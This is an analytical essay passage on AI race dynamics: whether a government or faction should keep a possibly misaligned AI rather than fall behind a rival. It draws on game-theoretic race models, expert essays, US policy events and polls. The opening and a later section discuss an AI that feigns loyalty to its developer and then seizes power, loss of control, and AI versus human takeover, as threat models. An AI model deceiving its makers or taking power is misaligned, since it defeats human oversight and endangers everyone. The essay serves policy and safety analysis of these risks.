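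An AI loyal to its developer, whether openly or secretly, could let him rule without needing people's support. In Padró i Miquel's model, a ruler falls as soon as his group deserts him, and that threat limits what he takes from its members. Forethought argues that AI could replace the soldiers and officials on whom even dictators rely, and eventually a coup leader's closest allies. People might back a developer because they fear his rival, but once he no longer needed them, he could take whatever he liked from them. If his AI had only pretended to be loyal, he would hold power only until the AI seized it for itself.

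## Is a rival's AI really the greater danger?

A faction that keeps a suspect AI because it fears a rival's must think that losing to the rival would be nearly as bad as losing control of its own AI, or far more likely. Some experts believe this. Others reply that a race to stay ahead would endanger even the winner. Most of them write about whether to race a rival rather than whether to back a suspect AI, but both choices depend on how bad it would be to come second.

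### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, so that a century of military progress could happen in less than a decade. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition was no larger, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000.

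Nuclear weapons might not protect the loser. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. A dictator who won could also stay in power for good, because robot police would never mutiny. Aschenbrenner admitted he did not know what the Chinese Communist Party intended, and that it might leave other countries alone, but he did not want to depend on its goodwill.

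He worried about loss of control too, and thought a lead would help to prevent it. A two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months at a critical moment to make its AI safe, while a two-month lead would leave no margin. He considered a treaty fanciful. The arms agreements of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more would have gained little. A country that cheated on an AI treaty might gain a few months and win everything. He wanted the United States to make sure of winning first, and then offer China non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

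Amodei reached a similar view from inside the industry. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain "robust military superiority". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he wrote that if every company in the democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. He preferred to deny them advanced chips for a few years, which would give the democracies time to build AI more carefully. In May 2026 Anthropic added that the political system where the most capable AI is first built would shape the rules for everyone else. By September, Amodei was urging the industry to slow down.

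The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, used the same reasoning against a call to prohibit superintelligence. It noted that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced investments of more than $53 billion and a plan to build superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes the institute's warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

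Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. China would have to let the United States build superintelligence rather than start a war to prevent it. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its rules, or disarm it without unbearable losses. The United States would also have to want those rules, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

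Even if the plan could work, it is a poor reason to keep a suspect AI. A faction that is two years ahead and begins to distrust its AI is in the situation Aschenbrenner wanted the lead for. If it will not spend six months of that lead finding out what is wrong, the lead has not made it any safer. His argument favours keeping the AI only when the race is close, which he thought was the most dangerous kind of race.

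### Why winning could be self-defeating

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, behave rationally and care above all about survival. They argue that, under these assumptions, a country would have to get past three dangers before it won anything.

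The first is war. If an American AI could disarm China's nuclear forces, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the AI was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid an attack, and each weakens the case for racing. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide its project, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, which would mean a close race with no time for safety. Chinese spying would not solve the problem either, because the United States gains no lead if spies can steal the AI, and China has more reason to attack if they cannot.

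The second danger is losing control of an AI strong enough to defeat any army. It could get that far ahead of everyone else's AI only if its abilities grew very quickly, which would leave its makers little time to learn to control it. Even if they succeeded, there would still be the third danger, a coup by the few people who commanded the AI, which could end the democracy the country had raced to save.

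The argument is more convincing about how much harm an uncontrolled AI could do than about how likely a loss of control is. Being able to beat an army does not by itself make an AI more inclined to disobey. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the likelihood, and a government that was 99 percent sure its engineers could control the AI would have much less to fear from this danger. The risk of war is also hard to judge. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over ostensibly harmless activity, and think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba in 1962.

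### Would each side hold back if the other did?

Supporters of racing usually treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a *trust dilemma*, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but each holds back only if it expects the other to. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the prisoner's dilemma but lowers the payoff when both sides race, because a race is dangerous, and the payoff from racing alone, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser.

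The table shows what one side gets in each case. The last column, calculated from the other four, shows how confident that side would have to be that its rival would hold back before holding back itself.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | It never holds back |
| After both objections | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
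| *The Manhattan Trap* | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

These numbers are illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to pay attention only to their order. Even so, the middle row supports their case less than they suggest. They write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but a side with the slightest doubt about its rival would still do better by racing. The 11 percent in the bottom row depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth 3, as in the other two rows, the side would need to be 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back.

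Their conclusion can still be defended on two further grounds. First, one side's choice affects the other's. Suppose China would hold back with a probability of 70 percent if the United States did, but only 40 percent if the United States raced. With the numbers in the middle row, holding back is then worth 2.1 and racing 1.8. Second, they set aside, in a footnote, the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's dominance. If the dangers made a race between the two sides worth less than 0, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that was certain to race.

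Supporters of racing also argue that slowing down would not make AI safer, because researchers need powerful models to study and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if models improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before a more dangerous one replaces it. They add that much safety research consists of tests, which help only if someone can stop when the results are bad. If a faction has decided that it can't stop, it therefore gains little from learning that its AI may be untrustworthy.

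### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman produced the first formal model of a race to build AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. If it is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster.

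A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The scale used earlier for the suspect AI is the same, except that it has v, the value of life under the rival's controlled AI, in place of 1 − e.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one is ahead in skill by a gap g. If the leader chooses a level of care s, the other team can win only by being less careful than s − g, so a victory is worth at most s − g to it. If it loses, it gets s(1 − e). It will cut corners to overtake unless losing is at least as good, so the leader can be only as careful as

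s = g/e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (e = 1), the leader's care is 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80 percent of the time. Halving the enmity raises the leader's care to 0.4, and so does doubling the lead. Aschenbrenner was therefore right, in this model, that a healthy lead makes the leader safer, but less hostility works just as well.

In the model, teams can become more dangerous if they know more about each other. Suppose that skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is total. If neither team knows anybody's skill, including its own, both choose a care of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. If both know everything, the leader's care equals its lead. The average lead is one third, so two thirds of races end in disaster. Teams that know they are equally skilled also know that a tiny cut in safety would win the race, so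 they undercut each other until almost no safety is left. A team that doesn't know the skill levels would only slightly improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, so it cuts less. Anyone designing an agreement would have to consider this, because the parties need to know whether the others are keeping it, but not necessarily how far along they are.

The model also gives a reason to doubt that a unilateral pause would only change who leads. It doesn't let a team withdraw, but that option is easy to add. A team with no competitor gains nothing by skipping precautions, so it would take them all. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, racing is worth 0.4 to the leader, while withdrawing is worth 0.5 because the rival would then win safely. In reality the rival might be careless anyway, or a third competitor might step in, and extra competitors can make the race more dangerous. But a leader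 who withdraws removes one of the rival's reasons to hurry.

### Four possible situations

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, models a simpler choice, in which two states each decide whether to race or pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which slows it down, but it is still competing, so one of the two always builds superintelligence. The winner's AI is safe if that state paused, but a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control.

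Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction. The surveys covered advanced AI in general and did not measure how much of the risk comes from racing. The assumption that a careful state faces no risk is also generous.

The model has four other numbers. The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead of the other. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. C is the harm from losing control, in which case both states get −C. Finally, σ is meant to capture uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but it works more like luck because one side always wins. The larger σ is, the less a state gains from being ahead or from cutting corners.

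Take a state whose rival is pausing. If it pauses too, it wins with probability P. If it races, its chance rises to R. Racing therefore gives it an extra R − P chance of gaining W, the difference between winning and losing. It also creates a 0.15 × R chance of ending in catastrophe instead of a safe win, which is a loss of 1 + C. The state will pause if

0.15 × R × (1 + C) ≥ (R − P) × W

In an even race with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, racing raises the state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The right side is then 0.32 and the left side is 0.123 × (1 + C), so the state pauses if C is at least 1.6. If its rival is racing, pausing would cut the state's chance of winning to 18 percent. By a similar comparison, it would then pause only if C were at least 8.9.

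These two thresholds produce three of the model's four situations:

- *Preemption*: if C is below 1.6, both states race, whatever they expect of each other.
- *Trust*: between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races otherwise. This is the trust dilemma.
- *Safe Harmony*: above 8.9, both pause even if they do not trust each other.

The fourth, *Subversion*, occurs only in an unequal race. Suppose one state would win 90 percent of the time if both behaved alike. If C is between about 1 and 3.7, this leader pauses and the weaker state races, which raises the weaker state's chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. The American Enterprise Institute feared something close to this, but here the leader would rather lose some of its advantage than take the risk of racing. If C is above 3.7, both pause.

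Although the model treats W and C separately, the thresholds depend only on W/(1 + C). That ratio measures how far a rival's safe victory falls short of one's own, as a share of the distance from victory to catastrophe. It equals 1 − v, so the table restates the results in terms of v for an even race. The first row is the example above, and each other row changes one thing in it.

| | Lowest v at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Lowest v at which it pauses even if its rival races |
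|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| More luck (σ = 0.2) | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk for both | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| The state's own AI carries a 40% risk | 0 | 0.44 |

According to the first row, a state will join a mutual pause if it would rather live under its rival's controlled AI than accept a 61 percent chance of victory and a 39 percent chance of losing control. Anyone who thinks losing control would probably kill everybody should find that preference easy to accept. The condition for a unilateral pause is much harder to meet, because the state must prefer its rival's rule to a gamble with a 90 percent chance of victory.

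The last row applies to a suspect AI. It assumes that the state can race only with an AI it thinks has a 40 percent chance of being misaligned, while its rival's racing still carries a 15 percent risk. The state should then join a mutual pause however bad the rival's rule would be. It should stop alone if that rule is worth at least 0.44, less than half the value required in the first row. Someone can therefore oppose a unilateral pause in general and still think a state should stop using a particular AI once the state has good reason to suspect that AI.

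### Rule by a rival or loss of control

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman describe how a rational government could choose to risk extinction. In their example, American leaders believe they have a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence if they build it. If they don't, they believe there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If they consider defeat as bad as extinction, they will go ahead, because a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20 percent chance. But if China would keep control of its AI, and the American leaders consider defeat less than half as bad as extinction, holding back is the safer choice.

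Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that reasoning like the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control of AI. The physicist Arthur Compton rejected such reasoning when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic bomb test would destroy the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

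Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, questioned rankings like Compton's in a 2025 blog post, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. He observed that current AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can try to reward an AI only for behaving well. People who seize absolute power are also likely to be worse than average. Davidson conceded that an AI takeover would itself be a sign that training had failed badly, and that such an AI might have values quite unlike ours.

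That concession weakens the argument considerably. An AI that took over would have deceived or overpowered its makers, so the polite behavior of today's chatbots is weak evidence of how it would treat people. Even a cruel ruler usually wants living subjects and needs air and food, while an AI needs none of these and could destroy people without any ill will. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill while building a hydroelectric dam. But a tyrant can torment people on purpose, and permanent rule by a sadist might be worse than extinction. Nobody can settle this by experiment, and a reasonable person could put v anywhere from very low to quite high.

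But a tyrant could come from either side, so a low opinion of tyrants is not necessarily a reason to want one's own side to win. Suppose that a rival's victory would certainly bring tyranny, and that a victory for one's own side would have a 30 percent chance of bringing an equally bad one. The difference in value between the two victories is then 30 percent smaller than if one's own side were sure to stay free. Someone who fears human takeover as much as Davidson does should worry about the American project as well as the Chinese one.

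A rival's victory may also be easier to recover from. Empires have collapsed and dictators have died, so people could hope to outlast a Chinese-run AI too. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would remove nearly everything that used to bring dictators down. If he is right, the two outcomes are about equally permanent, and the choice depends on which is worse to live under and how likely each is.

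### Where the two sides disagree

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would let a country dominate its rivals. If each generation of AI is only somewhat better than the last, a country might dominate a rival 15 generations behind but not one a single generation behind. A large lead would also be hard to keep. They rate the security of leading AI companies at 2 or 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, which would not stop a determined state from stealing a model. Aschenbrenner was just as worried about theft and wanted the companies to tighten security around their research. Until they do, an American company that races ahead may be developing AI that China can steal.

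AI that quickly improved itself could still produce a large lead. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that people would also be most likely to lose control in that case, and a country that has lost control of its AI has not won. Their argument and Katzke and Futerman's thus cover opposite cases. If the winner's advantage is huge, the race is extremely dangerous, and if it is small, there is less reason to race. A supporter of racing could answer that AI may fall in between, strong enough to matter in a war but still controllable. That is possible, but coming second would then be less frightening, and the loser would have more time to catch up.

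They also disagree about how likely a powerful AI is to be misaligned. Amodei rejects both the view that training inevitably makes AI seek power and the view that it never could. Aschenbrenner expected serious difficulties that a few extra months of work might overcome. If they are right, a careful leader could win safely, and it makes sense to want the lead. But this argument is about AI in general. If a faction's tests have given it reason to suspect its own AI, that evidence is more specific, and the faction should give it more weight than general optimism.

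Finally, the rival may not be racing at all. Rendall and colleagues judge that China is not, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree. Even Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party recognized the importance of AI. But he believed the Party would start racing once it saw how quickly AI was improving, whereas his critics fear that American racing would persuade it to start.

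The people on each side are not entirely independent. Amodei runs a company that would benefit from keeping chips out of Chinese hands. Leonard Dung co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and the papers by Rendall and by Roussel, so the agreement among these three papers counts for less than if three separate groups had reached the same conclusion. Two of Roussel's other co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the call to prohibit superintelligence. Max Tegmark, who called Amodei's strategy "fundamentally flawed" in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, co-founded that institute.

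## Do governments and the public already reason this way?

American politicians and executives have warned since 2017 that China could overtake the United States in AI, usually while arguing about a law or a budget. These warnings do not by themselves show that the speakers would accept an unsafe AI to avoid a worse Chinese one. A senator who cites China against a safety law may believe that American AI is already safe, or that the law would not make it safer. The clearest evidence would be an official admitting that an AI could be dangerous and keeping it anyway because of what China might build.

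### The race argument in Washington

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American alarm about Chinese AI to that plan. It draws on a 2026 paper about how technology companies have used the fear of China, which the article's author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim.

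Technology companies were making this argument to the American government by 2017. According to the New Yorker, Altman told intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that if it restricted technologies such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large contracts.

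Under President Joe Biden, some officials came to believe that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would dominate for good, which in the support condition means a very wide value gap. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in 2021 and 2022, a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a concern about China. In October 2022, the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. These export controls responded to a rival's AI without requiring anyone to tolerate a dangerous one at home. They could even make a suspect AI easier to drop, because a slower rival leaves more time to build a replacement.

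The campaign against California's SB 1047 is more relevant. The bill, introduced in 2024, would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though not necessarily because of that warning. Testing a model is much less drastic than giving it up, but the tests might have revealed that a model was unsafe. Anyone who opposed them because of China was therefore choosing to know less about an AI that the United States would keep using.

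President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. David Sacks, then his chief adviser on AI, said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". In July, the administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Michigan Public (2025) reported that states could lose some federal funding under the plan if they passed AI laws that Washington considered burdensome. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) illustrates the race argument with a quote from Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

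People have also used the argument to support opposite policies. At an event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Anthropic's Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls export controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies say they want America to win, and both would profit from the policy they recommend. Transformer acknowledges that some people who talk about the race sincerely believe in it. But readers can't tell from a mention of China whether a speaker is sincere, or how much danger from American AI the speaker would accept.

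### The order that Trump postponed

In April 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street's banks to an urgent meeting to warn them about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was extraordinarily good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic had said the model was too dangerous to release to the public. The administration then drafted an executive order under which AI companies could volunteer new models for government testing before releasing them.

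Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, in front of AI executives, but he called off the ceremony a few hours before. He told reporters that the United States was "leading China" and that he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). He did not specify which parts he disliked, according to Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026). Reuters also reported that the industry's advocates feared the order could hurt profits by delaying new models, so China may not have been the only consideration.

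Twelve days later Trump signed a slightly weaker version. It gave the government 30 days to test a model instead of 90 (Sheehan, 2026, *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). The testing was still voluntary. The order also set up a clearinghouse through which agencies, technology companies and operators of power grids and hospitals could find and fix software flaws (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

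This is closer to fear of replacement than the campaign against SB 1047 was, because the president himself delayed a safeguard, citing China, when his officials were alarmed about an American model. But the delay was short, and the order would not have taken any model out of service. The main danger was also that criminals or spies would use Mythos to break into computers, rather than that Mythos had goals of its own.

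Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that such tests would make America lose its lead. Since 2023 Chinese companies have had to register their public chatbots with the government and test them extensively before release. The companies ask each model thousands of questions, many politically sensitive, and it must answer at least 90 percent "correctly". Some companies waited months for approval, and others moved into industrial AI instead. Yet in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reduced the market value of American technology companies by hundreds of billions of dollars.

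China therefore caught up under heavier rules than Trump had considered. It might have caught up faster without them, and testing for forbidden opinions is quite different from testing for misalignment. Sheehan attributes China's progress mainly to its researchers and large technology companies. But if he is right that rules matter less than money, talent and computing power, politicians who cite China are exaggerating the disadvantage of a month of testing.

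### The ban in June and Trump's remarks in September

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House banned two of Anthropic's advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Congress had passed no AI safety law, so officials relied on export controls. The government was determined to stay ahead of China, but it still went without two of the country's leading models. One would expect the opposite from a government that feared what might replace them.

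However, the ban was brief and affected only one company, so the loss from removal was small and the ban is consistent with the support condition. Fear of China might even have been a reason for the ban, if Chinese hackers were among the people who could get around the safeguards. The decision would have been harder if every leading American model had had the same flaw and engineers had needed a year to fix it.

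In September Trump talked as though there were no danger to weigh against the race. The day after Amodei called for a slowdown, he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). A day later he called the warnings a hoax and said that robots were not going to take over the world. He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). On 29 September, after a White House summit with technology executives, he ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and the executives signed a separate accord (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

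China came up repeatedly in Trump's remarks, but they are poor evidence that he feared a rival's AI would take the place of an American one. Someone who believes an AI is safe would keep it even if no rival existed. We therefore can't tell from his denial of the danger how much risk he would accept if he took it seriously. Perhaps his wish to win made the danger easier to dismiss, but his remarks aren't enough to establish that.

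Mike Johnson, the House speaker, came closer. He wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but he also thought losing the country's edge over China would threaten national security. Bessent had been blunter earlier in the year. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation, Bessent wrote on social media that "the real threat to AI safety" was allowing any country but the United States to set the global standard. Like Vance in 2025, both men took AI's dangers seriously and still worried about coming second, but neither was deciding what to do about an AI that had failed a test.

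Sacks, by then out of government, reacted differently. He accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors, but he also told the companies that if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, "I support your decision to be responsible". He is unlikely to have said this if he thought the country could not give up any of its AI.

### What China says it wants

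Much of the American fear depends on the belief that China is trying to build superintelligence first. Chinese leaders have not announced any such goal. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through many industries, boost the economy and help the country cope with demographic change. The government promised in its 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits it to very little. It also has not concentrated the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would probably require.

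China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Transformer takes this to mean that Chinese policymakers see AI as a tool for the whole economy rather than a decisive weapon like the atomic bomb. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, since steam power helped Britain dominate much of the world. But it suggests that officials expect adoption to take a long time, in which case a few months' lead would matter less.

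Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer plays this down by pointing out that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Alibaba's superintelligence plan, at more than $53 billion, makes the Chinese effort look much larger, but American companies are still spending far more on data centres and have better access to advanced chips. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute in Beijing, thinks an AI would need a body with which to act in the physical world.

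Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the paper on which Transformer's article is based, so the two sources are not independent. There could also be a secret project that published plans don't mention. But the available evidence suggests that some Chinese companies want superintelligence, while their government is more interested in applying ordinary AI.

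American policy could change that. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but the experts in the Global Times were similarly suspicious of American motives. If officials in Beijing share that suspicion, they could cite American ambitions as a reason to avoid safety rules, just as politicians in Washington cite Chinese ambitions.

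### What Americans tell pollsters

A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, found that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop it until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported this finding, and takes this as a sign that a moratorium would be popular. But respondents could agree that a dangerous technology should wait without having to give anything up. Their answers would have been more informative if the question had said that waiting meant letting China take the lead.

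Change Research, a polling company, put that choice to 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. More Republicans supported such rules than opposed them. The company had found a similar majority among 2,299 voters in March 2025, even though most of them also wanted to preserve America's lead and slow China down. Losing a lead is a fairly mild outcome, though, and some voters might have answered differently if the question had described life under a Chinese-run superintelligence, as Vance did.

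Other polls let respondents avoid the choice. In a June 2024 poll reported by TIME and conducted by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favours slower development, half of the voters wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and stop any country from building a powerful AI. Only 23 percent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. But the first option would also hold China back, so the result does not show that the voters who chose it would accept a Chinese lead.

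Many Americans want their country to lead in AI when asked only about leadership. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34 percent called it somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not important at all. Among Republicans, 54 percent gave one of the top two answers, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race. In that survey, people who knew more about AI cared more about leading.

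Yet the public does not share Trump's belief that the United States is ahead. In the Pew survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent saw the two as about equal, and a third were not sure. People who think their country is behind may want it to hurry, but they may also feel that it has less to lose by stopping, since it has no lead to give up.

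People who want their country to lead can also want rules. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll in which more people supported guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. A coalition of creative organisations that wants to protect its members from AI commissioned the poll, so the choice of questions deserves some suspicion.

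### Does mentioning China change people's minds?

America's New Majority Project asked Americans about AI policy before and after raising the threat of Chinese leadership. At first, 66 percent preferred policies that limited rapid AI development in the United States, and 19 percent preferred policies that allowed it. After respondents considered the threat, support for limits fell to 50 percent, and 33 percent wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible. In its advice on using the data, the organisation notes that the Chinese threat can "soften support" for restrictions.

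The shift of about 15 points is consistent with the idea that fear of a rival makes people more tolerant of risk at home. But the pollsters asked the same people twice, and some may have guessed which answer was wanted. No comparison group answered twice without hearing about China. Even after hearing about China, more people wanted limits than speed. In the same poll, 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. That distrust could matter more than the shift if the race is a trust dilemma.

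Researchers ran a better-controlled experiment for a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, described in the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They randomly assigned respondents to read one of three short news articles or, as a control, no article. In the first article, a national security official urged the United States to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. In the second, Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. In the third, Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to common humanity. Everyone then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

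The call to stay ahead of China made little difference to either answer. Musk's warning was the only article with a clear effect, which was to reduce agreement with military investment by 27 percent. People's answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, so they were not simply choosing one policy over the other. On average, they weakly supported both.

Talk of China may still influence opinion. Before the articles, the researchers told everyone, including the control group, that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning, so the experiment measured only what a nationalist message added once people were already thinking about China. The questions were also about military spending and cooperation rather than domestic safety rules, and ChatGPT did not yet exist. A more direct test would be to tell a random half of respondents that China was going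 to carry on developing AI, then ask everyone whether the government should withdraw an American AI that had failed its safety tests.

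## Do companies and political camps back AI developers for the same reason?

Some founders of AI companies put this motive in writing before they had built any AI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn startup-like pay. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation, according to Tom's Hardware, and OpenAI launched about six months after the email. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces Altman's message, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

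Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI the next year to counter it. In 2016 Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He feared that Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, could create a dictatorship with AI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a 2017 message in which two of OpenAI's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that they shared this fear. For that reason, they wrote, it was a bad idea to give him enough control over OpenAI to become a dictator himself.

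The emails document a fear of a rival developer, but in 2015 OpenAI had no AI to distrust or withdraw. Altman was proposing to enter a race. He was also pitching to a rich man who already distrusted Google, so Altman had a reason to appeal to that fear.

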